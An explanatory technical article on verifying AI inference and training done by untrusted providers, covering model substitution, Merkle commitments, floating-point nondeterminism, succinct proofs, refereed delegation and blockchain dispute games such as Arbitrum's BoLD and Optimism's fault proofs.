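# Checking AI computation done by untrusted providers: succinct proofs and dispute games

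## Checking a computation done on someone else's machine

Verifiable computation is the branch of cryptography that deals with checking work done on someone else's machine without repeating it. Computer scientists have studied it since the early 1990s. Large AI models have given it a new use, because few of the people who rely on these models could run them themselves. Instead, they send a prompt to a company that owns the hardware and get text back.

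Suppose a client pays for answers from Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, or weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. The provider, the company that runs the computation, could instead use the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, or a copy of the large model with each weight rounded to eight bits. Both need less memory and fewer chips, but the client pays the same price. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this model substitution and notes that a provider may do it without intending to cheat, for instance when the large model is busy and requests have to be sent to another model. Third parties can also interfere. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a routing service between developer and user that swaps in a cheaper model, and an attacker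 who tampers with the text in transit.

Clients can't reliably tell from the answers alone whether a provider ran the advertised model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, and accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as chance. Asking a model about its own size or precision gave a correct answer less than 5% of the time. Audits have improved since. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it, then counts the outliers. With 200 requests to a provider that used a different model for 10% of its replies, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the audit never detected it. Even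 a perfect audit of this kind would only assess a provider's traffic as a whole, so a client who needed to check one important answer still couldn't tell which model produced it.

### What there is to check

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the agreed weights, x is the input, r is a random seed, y is the returned output, and F is the exact procedure for computing y. The seed is needed because a language model usually picks each next token (a word or a piece of one) by drawing from a list of probabilities, and the seed fixes the draws. The client must check the equation with far less work than computing F, since a client able to compute F would not need the provider.

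The same equation covers training, where F is a training step or a whole training run, x includes the data, and y is the new set of weights. Providers are tempted to cheat in similar ways. For example, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions a fine-tuning service that skips part of the customer's data or uses different settings from those it declared.

Under the threat model, meaning the list of things a dishonest party might do, the provider may send any output and any supporting evidence. It must therefore not be able to choose the other terms of the equation. If it picked the seed r, it could try different seeds until the model produced a reply it preferred, and that reply would satisfy the equation. Solberg prevents this by deriving the seed from a random number that the client supplies, together with the prompt, the weights and the decoding settings. The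 definition of F also needs a rule for when a reply ends. Otherwise every opening stretch of a correct reply would itself count as correct, and a provider could save money by cutting replies short. And x has to be the whole input, because if the provider puts hidden instructions in front of the client's prompt, the equation may hold for an input that the client never saw. No such scheme can stop a provider from refusing to answer.

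Cryptographers call a checking scheme *complete* if an honest provider passes. Its *soundness error* is the probability that the client accepts a false claim from a provider who cheats as well as its computing power allows. For Sable, Solberg derives a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, per attempt. A provider can make many attempts by building candidate proofs in private and sending only one that passes. The bound on its chance of success grows in proportion to the number of attempts, so a provider who made 2⁶⁰ of them would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴³, about one in nine trillion.

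A proof is *zero knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This matters when the weights are a trade secret, because the client learns nothing about W except that it matches an agreed fingerprint and produced y. The provider still reads the client's prompt, and hiding the prompt takes different techniques. Not every succinct proof is zero knowledge. Sable's proofs leak a little about the weights each time, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are public.

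### Fingerprints for very large files

The equation includes W, which for a large model is hundreds of gigabytes of numbers. The client cannot hold that much data, so it needs a short value that identifies W. A cryptographic hash function provides one by mapping a file of any size to a short string, typically 256 bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same string, so whoever publishes a file's hash has committed to that file and cannot later substitute another.

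A plain hash has one drawback. To check a single weight against it, the client would need the entire file. A Merkle tree removes this drawback by hashing in layers. Take a file in four blocks, w₁ to w₄, and write H for the hash function:

- The bottom layer holds one hash per block: h₁ = H(w₁), h₂ = H(w₂), h₃ = H(w₃), h₄ = H(w₄).
- The middle layer hashes these in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
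- The root is H(h₁₂, h₃₄), and the root is the commitment.

Suppose the client holds only the root and wants to see the third block. The provider sends w₃ and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. The client computes h₃ from w₃, then h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, then the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄, and compares this root with the one it already had. If the provider had altered w₃, the two roots would differ, unless the provider had found two inputs with the same hash. Each doubling of the file adds only one hash to what the provider must send, so a file with a billion blocks requires about thirty hashes.

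The same method works for the trace, the sequence of intermediate values that a computation passes through. A provider can commit to the trace with one root and open any part of it on request. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) builds a scheme on this alone, in which the client inspects a few random places in the trace. The scheme takes little computation, but its soundness is weaker. If a provider falsified one value in a hundred and the client checked fifty random values, the provider would escape detection about 60% of the time. Succinct proofs and dispute games also use commitments, but combine them with methods that catch a single wrong step.

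If the provider supplies the root, it can supply the small model's root, run the small model, truthfully prove that the committed weights produced the reply, and charge for the large model. Solberg therefore has a public registry publish the commitment when the model is released, and does not accept one from the provider. For an open-weight model, users need little trust in the registry, since anyone can download the weights and recompute the root. The registry also publishes a fingerprint of every constant in F outside the weights, because a provider who could choose those constants could change the function without changing W.

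If the model is secret, only the developer can recompute anything. The commitment shows that the same weights produced every answer, but clients have only the developer's word that these are the weights it advertised. This is still enough to deal with a dishonest routing service, where the client trusts the developer but not the service.

### Why honest machines disagree

So far F has been a function with one correct output for each input, but this is not quite true on the chips that run AI models. They store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

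Two machines can add the same numbers correctly and get different results if they add them in a different order. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, the next number after 1.0 is roughly 1.0078, and anything between the two rounds to the nearer one. If a machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which is just past the halfway point, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If a machine adds 0.0016 and 1.0 first, the sum, 1.0016, rounds down to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.0.

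A graphics processor (GPU) computing one layer of a language model adds up thousands of products at a time, splitting the sum into pieces that run in parallel. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the split depends on the software library and on how many requests the chip handles together, so other customers' traffic can change the last digits of a client's answer. Part of the order of addition is built into the chip and varies between generations. For example, the matrix units of NVIDIA's A100 add products in blocks of eight.

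Differences in the last digit can change the text a language model produces, because the model uses these numbers to choose each token. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run gave them 46.64% and 46.65%. Each run took the likelier word, so the texts diverged from there. They also ran one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the likeliest token to rule out chance. The standard deviation of its accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 9 percentage points, and its response length differed by up to 9,000 tokens.

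A client who re-runs the computation and gets different text has therefore not shown that the provider cheated, and a provider who did cheat can blame rounding. Higher precision reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the same tests, 32-bit arithmetic brought the variation close to zero, but Yuan and colleagues also give an example in which the order of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 changes the last bits of the result even at 32 bits. Many GPUs also shorten the inputs of nominally 32-bit matrix products without warning, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains.

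One way to make honest machines agree is to fix the conditions they run under. Cankaya got identical bits from run to run (bitwise reproducibility) after fixing the chip model, the software versions, the number format, the batch size and the way the AI model was split across chips. Different physical cards of the same chip model agreed. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces, bit for bit, what several kinds of NVIDIA GPU compute. Honest machines therefore disagree mostly because of unrecorded settings, and rarely because of true randomness.

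The other remedy is to use integer arithmetic. Quantization replaces the model's floating-point numbers with lower-precision ones, and if these are integers and the sums stay in integers, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In units of 0.0001, the three numbers above are 16, 27 and 10,000, which add up to 10,043 in any order. Solberg stores the weights and the values they multiply as integers between −127 and 127. A sum of 32,768 such products cannot exceed 2²⁹, so it fits in an ordinary 32-bit integer without rounding. Rounding happens once, after the sum, at a point specified in the definition of F. Functions that are hard to compute with integers, such as exponentials, are replaced by lookups in a published table.

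Storing the weights as integers does not guarantee reproducible results. Cankaya found results that changed under identical conditions only in runs of integer-quantized models. This happened because some of the software for these models converts the weights back to floating point and then adds up the partial results in whatever order they arrive.

This remedy rounds the weights, as the cheating provider did at the start, but here the client agrees to the integer model beforehand, and W means the integer weights. The integer model is somewhat less accurate than the original. With Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Solberg found that the integer version and the 16-bit original gave the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. On two standard sets of exam questions, the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7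 percentage points of the originals. That loss seems tolerable for many uses, but a client who wants the exact model the developer released can't get it this way.

### One party with a proof, or two with a referee

With a succinct proof, or SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), only the provider has to run the computation. The provider rewrites it as a huge system of equations between whole numbers modulo a prime, with a variable for every intermediate value, and produces a short certificate that it knows values satisfying all the equations. Most systems for language models are built on sum-check, a protocol that reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a claim about a single random point. Anyone can check the certificate later, without having the weights or repeating the computation. The guarantee depends only on cryptographic assumptions. Xia and colleagues report that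 proving takes the provider orders of magnitude longer than the computation itself.

A dispute game replaces this work with a chance for others to challenge the result. The provider posts its result with a commitment, and anyone may re-run the computation and object within a set period called the challenge window. If someone does, the two sides play a game before a referee, a trusted party with little computing power, which may be the client or a program on a blockchain. The game narrows the disagreement, typically by bisection (repeatedly halving the disputed stretch), until one small step remains, and the referee checks only that step. The provider does little extra work when nobody objects. However, the client has to assume that at least one honest party is watching and has the resources to re-run the model, because a false result becomes final if no one objects in time. In *TAO*, a dispute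 game for neural networks, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) assume that challengers have about as much computing power as the provider.

Floating-point arithmetic causes problems for both succinct proofs and dispute games. A proof needs equations with exact solutions, so designers generally use integers instead. In a dispute game, two honest parties whose machines round differently would accuse each other, so designers either require bit-identical results or, as Yao and colleagues do, allow results to differ by a small measured amount. A third approach uses trusted hardware. The chip signs a statement of which code it ran, and the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

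A proof or a dispute game can establish that y = F(W, x, r), but not that the model is any good. Xia and colleagues stress that a valid proof certifies only the relation its designers encoded. If the model outputs a made-up legal precedent, the provider can still give a valid proof that the agreed weights produced it. If the developer trained the model on poisoned data, or someone planted a hidden trigger in the weights before the registry published the commitment, every honest run of that model will still pass.

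## Refereed delegation, the original dispute game

Suppose a client sends the same job to two cloud providers and they return different answers. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, showed that even a client with very little computing power can find out which answer is right, as long as at least one provider is honest. They called this refereed delegation, and the journal version is *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

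The idea of having two powerful parties argue before a weak judge is older. Theorists call this a refereed game, and Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied it in "Making Games Short" (1997). According to Nehab and Teixeira's *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the first protocol of this kind let the referee settle a dispute in a number of exchanges that grows logarithmically with the computation's length. However, it needed private channels between the referee and each party. Canetti and colleagues removed that need by having the parties send hashes, which suits a blockchain, where anyone can read the messages. The designers of the blockchain system Truebit independently found essentially the same game, though in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) they credit Canetti, Riva and Rothblum with having it first.

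### Twenty rounds for a million steps

The protocol treats a computation as a machine that moves from one state to the next. A state S includes everything that can affect later steps, meaning the whole memory, the disks and the processor's registers. A fixed function STEP carries out one instruction, so Sᵢ₊₁ = STEP(Sᵢ). Canetti and colleagues described the machine as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Nehab and Teixeira restate the protocol for a memory divided into numbered words, which is closer to a real computer and easier to follow.

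Each state has a Merkle root, computed over all its words. The referee must know the root of the starting state, which contains the program and its input. It never sees a full state after that. The game then runs as follows:

1. Both providers send the root of their final state. If the two roots are equal, there is no dispute and the client accepts the result.
2. Otherwise the referee asks both providers for the root of their state at the midpoint.
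3. If the midpoint roots match, the referee continues with the second half of the computation. If they differ, it continues with the first half.
4. The referee repeats this until the remaining stretch is a single step, with matching roots before it and different roots after it.
5. The referee checks that step itself.

Take a computation of 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576. Provider A is honest, and provider B computes correctly until it falsifies step 700,000 and carries on from the false state. The search goes like this:

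| Round | Referee asks for the root after step | A and B | Stretch that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | match | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | differ | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | match | 655,360 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | differ | 655,360 to 720,896 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,999 | match | 699,999 to 700,000 |

The providers send two final roots and then two more in each of the 20 rounds, for a total of 42 hashes, or 1,344 bytes at 32 bytes each. A computation a thousand times longer would need only ten more rounds.

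If each round is slow, the referee can reduce the number of rounds by cutting the stretch into more than two pieces each time. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* gives the number of rounds as log t / log c, for a computation of t steps and c pieces per round. With 32 pieces, the example takes four rounds, but each provider must send 31 roots per round, so the total rises from 42 hashes to 250.

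### Checking one step

After round 20, the referee has one root that both providers accept, for the state after step 699,999, and two competing roots for the state after step 700,000. It doesn't have the full memory for any of these states, which in this example is 2³⁰ eight-byte words, or about eight gigabytes. But a single instruction reads or writes only a few words, and a Merkle tree lets a provider prove the values of those words individually.

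The referee asks one of the providers for an access log, a list of every read and write in the disputed step. Each entry gives the address, the word stored there before the access, and the sibling hashes that connect this word to the root. Suppose the instruction adds two numbers and stores the sum. The referee reads the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, and checks it against the agreed root. It then reads the instruction at that address, checks it in the same way, and gets the addresses of the two numbers from it. At each entry the referee works out for itself which address must come next, and it rejects the log if the provider listed a different one.

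To apply a write, the referee first checks the old word at the destination against the current root. It then replaces that word with the new one and recomputes the hashes up to the root, using the same sibling hashes. These are still correct because nothing else in memory has changed, so the result is the root of the updated memory. After the last write, the referee compares its root with the one the provider claimed. If they match, that provider wins the dispute, and otherwise it loses.

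The addition takes six accesses: four reads (the counter, the instruction and the two numbers) and two writes (the sum and the new value of the counter). With 30 siblings per access, the log contains 180 hashes. The whole dispute therefore takes 222 hashes, or about seven kilobytes, plus a few memory words. The referee computes 248 hashes and does one addition, which takes a laptop less than a millisecond.

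### Why an honest provider cannot lose

Throughout the search, the providers agree about the state at the left end of the stretch and disagree about the state at the right end. This is true at the start because both begin from the known root and have sent different final roots. It stays true after every round because the midpoint becomes the new left end if the liar's midpoint root matches the honest one, and otherwise becomes the new right end. Whatever the liar sends, the search ends at a single step where the providers agree about the state before it and disagree about the state after it.

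The honest provider sends only true roots, so a root that both providers accept must be true. The referee then asks one provider for the access log. If it asks the honest provider, the log leads from the true root before the step to the true root after it, and the honest provider wins. If it asks the liar, the log must lead from a true root to a false one. The referee chooses the addresses and does the arithmetic, so the liar can falsify only the words and their siblings. A false word passes the check against a true root only if the liar has found two inputs with the same hash.

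The liar's roots don't have to come from any real computation. For example, B could send A's root for the state after step 786,432 even though it had falsified step 700,000. The search would then move past the first false step and end at a later one, where B's claims change from true to false again. B still loses, because one such step is enough.

The game needs more care with a neural network, because each neuron's value depends on many earlier neurons, not only the one before it. In Anchuri and colleagues' version, the trace lists every neuron's value in a fixed order and pairs each value with a hash of all the values before it. Once two traces differ, these hashes differ in every later entry, so bisection finds the first neuron on which the providers disagree. All the inputs to that neuron come earlier in the list, so the providers agree on them. The referee opens those inputs and the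 corresponding weights, and recomputes that one neuron.

The proof also assumes that the honest provider can answer every question, and that the referee counts silence as a loss, since otherwise a liar could stall forever. To reach the first midpoint, a provider re-runs half the computation. If it keeps a copy of the state at the left end of the disputed range, the next question takes at most a quarter of the computation, then an eighth, and so on, so the total stays below one extra run. Hashing may be the larger burden, since the provider has to compute a root over its entire memory for each of the 20 questions. When the providers agree, each of them hashes only the final state.

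### When every provider lies

If both providers return the same wrong answer, the referee has nothing to settle and the client accepts it. The background section of *Specular* (2022), a paper on blockchain execution, therefore describes the two servers as non-colluding. The client would get very little protection from two providers that have the same owner or rent the same compromised machines, or from a second provider that copies the first one's answer instead of computing its own.

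The game guarantees a correct answer only if at least one provider is honest. If all the providers lie, but in different ways, it still produces a winner. Suppose two providers falsify step 500,000 identically and then diverge at step 900,000. Bisection leads to step 900,000, and the referee checks that step starting from a false state that both providers accept. One provider passes the check, and its wrong answer stands. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *Verde*, which adapts refereed delegation to machine learning: if all k providers are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes k − 1 of them and accepts the last one's answer.

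This is still a much weaker condition than majority voting requires. If nine providers out of ten collude, a majority vote accepts their false result, but in a dispute game the honest tenth provider wins against all of them. The client must hire at least two providers, so the overhead is at least twice the work of running the computation once. Blockchain systems avoid routine duplication by letting one provider post a result and using deposits and a challenge window to attract an honest challenger.

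### More than two providers

When providers give k different answers, the simplest method is to play the games one after another, with each winner meeting the next claimant. This takes k − 1 games, and an honest provider that enters early may have to play nearly all of them. Each provider can instead simultaneously play everyone it disagrees with. This is faster, but Nehab and Teixeira point out that the honest provider soon runs out of computing power.

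In a knockout tournament, the providers play in pairs and the winners advance. There are still k − 1 games in total, but those in the same stage run in parallel, and no provider plays more than about log₂ k games. With 1,024 different answers to the computation in the example, an honest provider plays ten games of 20 rounds each, or 200 rounds. Played one after another, the 1,023 games would take 20,460 rounds.

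A client that has hired three cloud companies can use any of these methods. The choice matters when anyone may enter, because an attacker can then join under thousands of names (a Sybil attack). An attacker could also sabotage a simple knockout. Parties with the same final root have no dispute with each other, so it is natural to let one of them play for the whole group. The attacker could post the correct root, get chosen to defend it, and lose on purpose.

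The remedy is for each party to commit at the outset to the entire sequence of state roots. Everyone who defends that commitment then has to give the same answers, so a saboteur cannot deliberately play badly. With this kind of tournament, Nehab and Teixeira reduce the number of games an honest party must play to the logarithm of the number of opponents, so doubling the number of fake identities adds only one game. But to prepare the commitment, a party has to update its Merkle tree after every step, which multiplies the length of the computation by the logarithm of the memory size, or 30 in the example. In their second version, parties therefore commit at first only to the states at regular intervals, and commit to more closely spaced states only where there is a dispute.

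### From Turing machines to real programs

Canetti and colleagues also built a prototype called Quin, which applies the protocol to ordinary Windows programs compiled for x86 processors. Each step is roughly one machine instruction, and the referee must be able to reproduce any instruction a dispute might end on. They ran Quin on commercial clouds with several parameter settings and concluded that the protocol was practical, and efficient for both the servers and the client. This was good evidence that refereed delegation could work on real software, but weaker evidence that it could work on neural networks, where the state can be many gigabytes of weights and a GPU runs thousands of operations in parallel. Arun and colleagues redesigned the game for this reason.

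Nehab and Teixeira built their tournament on a different machine, a RISC-V emulator developed by the blockchain company Cartesi. The emulated computer runs Linux, and its disks are part of the state, so a program can use files and system services without depending on anything outside the Merkle tree.

### Why honest providers must get the same bits

The correctness argument assumes that STEP has exactly one right result. The assumption fails if the program reads the clock, draws fresh random numbers or depends on which thread finishes first, unless the parties fix these things in advance and treat them as part of the input. For a language model, the things to fix include the random seed.

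Rounding is harder to deal with. If two honest providers use chips that add numbers in different orders, their roots will stop matching at the first sum that rounds differently, and bisection will lead the referee to that sum. The referee then adds the numbers in its own order and rules against one of the honest providers.

A dishonest provider could exploit this by computing the early steps exactly as the referee would and falsifying a later one, expecting the honest provider's chip to round differently before the false step. Bisection would stop at the rounding difference, and the referee would rule against the honest provider without checking the false step. Under these rules, the one-honest-party guarantee therefore depends on bitwise reproducibility.

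### Weaker assumptions than most SNARKs

The protocol needs only one honest provider and a collision-resistant hash function, meaning one for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Any such function will do, so if cryptographers broke one, users could switch to another.

Most SNARKs need stronger assumptions. Some depend on number theory problems that a large quantum computer could solve, such as computing discrete logarithms. Others use only hash functions but require stronger assumptions about them. Because a SNARK is non-interactive, the provider typically generates the checker's random questions by hashing its own messages, and the security proof treats the hash function as if its outputs were truly random. Theorists have also shown that SNARKs essentially imply the existence of extractable hash functions, for which anyone who produces a valid hash must know an input that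 leads to it. This is a stronger property than collision resistance.

The referee in a bisection game asks no random questions, so a dishonest provider can't improve its chances by preparing many false traces in private and submitting the one most likely to pass, as it could with a proof system such as Sable. An honest opponent will defeat any false trace unless the trace contains a hash collision.

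For some computations, refereed delegation needs no cryptographic assumptions. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum describe a protocol in which the client sends one message to each provider and gets one back. As long as one provider is honest, the client has only a small chance of accepting a wrong answer, even from a liar with unlimited computing power. The journal version states the result for circuits that are shallow enough to run very fast in parallel and regular enough for a program with very little memory to describe. The protocol builds partly on Feige and Kilian's techniques. As of 2013, every known one-round protocol with a single provider was secure only against liars with limited computing power.

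## Dispute games in use on blockchains

Ethereum, a public blockchain, can serve as the referee in a dispute game. All its nodes execute the same small programs, called smart contracts, so no single party can change a contract's result. Computation on Ethereum is expensive, but the referee checks only one step of the disputed computation.

Most of the dispute games running on Ethereum belong to optimistic rollups. A rollup is a separate blockchain that executes its users' transactions and then posts them to Ethereum, along with a commitment to the resulting state, which includes everyone's balances. In an optimistic rollup, a contract on Ethereum accepts the posted state unless someone challenges it in time. The provider is whoever posts the state, the contract is the referee, and the clients are the users, who can't withdraw money to Ethereum until the state is final. If a false state became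 final, an attacker could withdraw other people's money. In February 2025 the three leading optimistic rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

Truebit preceded these systems and was more ambitious, offering a market for any computation. Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner described it in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*. A client posts a task and a reward, a lottery picks a provider, and anyone who puts down a deposit may check the answer and challenge it. The game narrows the dispute to one step of a simulated processor. Each reply has a time limit, so a game can last no longer than the sum of these limits. Teutsch and Reitwießner assumed that nobody could keep a particular transaction out of Ethereum, because miners can't easily tell what a transaction does without executing it.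 The designers of Arbitrum and its successors dropped that assumption, which is the main reason their games can last for weeks.

### Arbitrum and the delay attack

Arbitrum's original protocol gives each player a chess clock. The clock starts with one full challenge window and runs only while that player has to move. A player whose clock reaches zero loses, so a game between two players takes at most two challenge windows.

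The difficulty comes from having many players. In the original protocol, anyone who posts a result puts down a deposit. Players with conflicting results face each other, and the loser forfeits the deposit and leaves. To limit costs, each player takes part in only one game at a time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, shows how an attacker can exploit this rule.

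The attacker enters under N names. One posts a false result, and the other N − 1 post the correct one. If the attacker can influence the order of transactions, it can make the false result's defender play all its accomplices before it meets an honest party. Each accomplice loses on purpose by giving false midpoints, and both players let their clocks run down, so each game takes two windows. The last game, against an honest opponent, can take two more, for a total of about 2N windows. With ten names and a one-week window, the attacker could delay every withdrawal for 20 weeks at the cost of ten deposits.

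Letting everyone play everyone else at once would remove the delay, but M honest parties and N corrupt ones would have to play M × N games, or 100 for ten of each. Every honest party would also need its own deposit, since it couldn't tell which of the others were honest. Arbitrum instead limited participation to an approved list of more than ten well-known parties. This stopped the attack, but users were safe only if at least one party on the list was honest.

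### BoLD's answer

According to Arbitrum's documentation, BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay) replaced the original protocol on the main chain, Arbitrum One, and its sister chain, Nova, on 12 February 2025. Anyone can take part. Like Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, BoLD prevents deliberate losses by making each player commit at the outset to the whole sequence of states. If an attacker's accomplice posts the correct history and then stops playing, any honest party can continue from there. The honest side needs only one deposit on the correct result, however many people defend it.

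Disputes in BoLD are also between claims rather than pairs of players. Bisecting a claim creates two smaller claims, and each claim has a timer that runs while it has no rival. The contract combines the timers of the smaller claims to decide which of the original results wins. Honest parties answer every false claim as soon as it appears, which stops its timer. The attacker can delay those answers only by censoring them. Assuming a limit on how long the attacker can do so, Alvarez and colleagues prove that a dispute ends within two windows, no matter how many false results the attacker posts.

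To reduce the hashing these commitments require, BoLD also starts with widely spaced states, as the second version of that tournament does. In Alvarez and colleagues' example of a computation with 2⁵⁵ steps, the players first hash every 2²⁵th state, which takes 2³⁰ hashes, and later hash the 2²⁵ states inside the disputed gap. The version in use has three levels, which narrow the dispute to one block of transactions, then to a large group of instructions, and then to a single instruction.

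According to Arbitrum's documentation on the economics of disputes, a disagreement can span at most 2⁶⁹ steps, so bisection takes about 70 moves. A provider deposits 3,600 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) to post results. Disputes at the two lower levels require further deposits of 555 and 79 ETH. Honest parties can pool money to fund their deposits, and they get them back.

The largest deposit is based on the harm that a delay causes. In October 2024 the contract held about $3.4 billion. If that money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay would cost its owners about $3.27 million. The deposit of 3,600 ETH was worth about $9.2 million at the exchange rate in the same document, nearly three times that loss.

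The two smaller deposits make it expensive to wear the defenders down. With the chosen values, an attacker must spend $6.46 for every dollar the honest side spends, even when Ethereum's transaction fees are very high. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would have required a deposit of a million ETH. These values are suited mainly to Arbitrum One. Nobody has tested them for other chains, so Arbitrum advises chains that adopt BoLD to keep their lists of approved parties. Using BoLD for AI workloads would also require recalculating the values.

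BoLD limits how long a dispute can last, but an honest party's costs can grow in direct proportion to the number of false results. In Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, those costs grow only with the logarithm of that number, but each stage has to finish before the next can start. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that with eight false results and a one-week window, a simple tournament could take five weeks and BoLD two. With two levels of detail, an attacker could stretch the tournament to 16 weeks using fewer than 80 deposits. Alvarez and colleagues work on a competing design and had to fill in some details of the multi-level tournament themselves. Still, they seem to be right that a tournament can take longer, because every extra stage adds at least one window if the attacker stalls.

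### Optimism's fault proofs

Optimism's main chain, OP Mainnet, started without a dispute game, so users had to trust its operators to post correct states, according to The Block's *OP Mainnet implements 'fault proofs' to strengthen rollup decentralization*. Optimism later introduced a game, which it calls a fault proof, that requires larger deposits as a dispute goes deeper. According to *OP Mainnet*, a profile by L2BEAT, a group that monitors rollups, posting a state requires a deposit of 0.08 ETH, and each further move requires a deposit about 9.5% larger than the one before. A dispute can go down 73 levels, at which point a single move requires about 60 ETH and the two sides have deposited a total of 691 ETH. A contract then executes the one remaining instruction on a simulated MIPS processor.

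As in Arbitrum's original protocol, a saboteur can post the correct result and defend it with false midpoints, because players don't commit to the whole history. Optimism counters this by letting anyone step into any dispute and attack or defend any claim, with all disputes running at once. Each side starts with three and a half days on its clock. An honest player who takes over from a saboteur may inherit a clock with almost no time left, so the contract usually extends it by three hours, and by more at two points in the game. These extensions can total 10 days and 3 hours, so with both clocks included, one line of play can last at most about 17 days.

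A dispute on Arbitrum delays all pending withdrawals. A dispute on OP Mainnet affects other users less, because the posted states are independent of one another and a user whose withdrawal depends on a disputed state can use a later one. L2BEAT points out that Optimism's design has a different weakness, since an attacker may be able to exhaust the honest side's resources by opening many disputes.

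| | Truebit (2017 design) | Arbitrum One with BoLD | OP Mainnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of dispute | One step of a simulated processor | One instruction | One instruction |
| Length of a dispute | log t / log c rounds for t steps and c pieces | About 70 moves | Up to 73 levels |
| Deposits | More than the expected prize for finding an error plus the cost of a game | 3,600 ETH to post; 555 and 79 ETH at the lower levels | 0.08 ETH to post; up to 691 ETH over all moves |
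| Time to respond | A limit for each reply | About 6.4 days | 3.5 days per side, plus extensions |
| Worst case | The sum of the time limits | About 15 days | About 17 days for one line of play |

Arbitrum's window lasts 6 days and 8 hours, though its documentation often rounds this to seven days. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* explains that the window is shorter because it was configured for 13-second blocks and Ethereum now produces one every 12 seconds. The 15 days in the table cover two windows and a two-day grace period, described in Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction*, during which an elected committee called the Security Council can step in.

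OP Mainnet has a similar human safeguard. After a game ends, a guardian has some time to invalidate the result before anyone can withdraw money based on it, according to Base's documentation of the shared software. Optimism's Security Council and the Optimism Foundation can also jointly replace the contracts immediately and without notice. Users of either rollup therefore have to trust these committees as well as the game.

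### Why the window lasts days

Alvarez and colleagues set the window to at least C + D. C is the longest total time an attacker could keep the honest party's transactions off Ethereum, which they put at about a week. D is the time an honest party needs to make all its moves without interference, which is several hours.

An attacker who controls enough of Ethereum to decide which blocks become part of the chain could post a false state and block every challenge until the challenge period ends. The week-long period is supposed to give the people who run Ethereum enough time to notice and agree on a response outside the protocol. They would have to watch closely, because the attacker doesn't need to block transactions continuously. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, an essay by L2BEAT's Donnoh, gives the example of a 70-move dispute in which the honest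 side makes 35 moves. Delaying each of those moves by about five hours would use up a seven-day clock.

People disagree about whether a week is necessary. L2BEAT lowered the minimum it expects of established rollups from seven days to five. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has argued that one or two days may be enough while a security council can still intervene, according to notes of the L2 Interop Working Group. Donnoh also considers treating such an attack as too unlikely to plan for, because attacking Ethereum would be very expensive. The window would then only have to cover milder censorship and the time for computation.

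For AI, the length of the wait depends on who referees the dispute. A client that hires two cloud companies and referees their dispute itself doesn't have to allow for censorship on a blockchain, so the window can shrink to roughly D, which would have to include the time to re-run the model. If the referee is a contract on Ethereum, the long wait applies to AI results too. A week's wait may be acceptable for a training run that took months, but not for a chatbot's reply. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) lists slow finality and trouble with approximate arithmetic as the two main limitations of dispute games for decentralized machine learning.

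### Who checks when nobody cheats

A long challenge window doesn't help if nobody is checking. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out that assuming someone else has checked always takes less effort than checking. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma.

A simple model shows why this problem is hard to escape. Suppose a check costs c, catching a false result earns R, and a fraction p of results are false. Checking is profitable only if pR is greater than c. If deposits deter cheating, p falls towards zero, so challengers stop checking and cheating becomes profitable again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. The provider cheats just often enough for checking to break even, so p = c/R, and challengers check often enough to keep the provider from cheating more. If a check costs $1 and a catch earns $1,000, one result in a thousand is false, and some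 of these go undetected.

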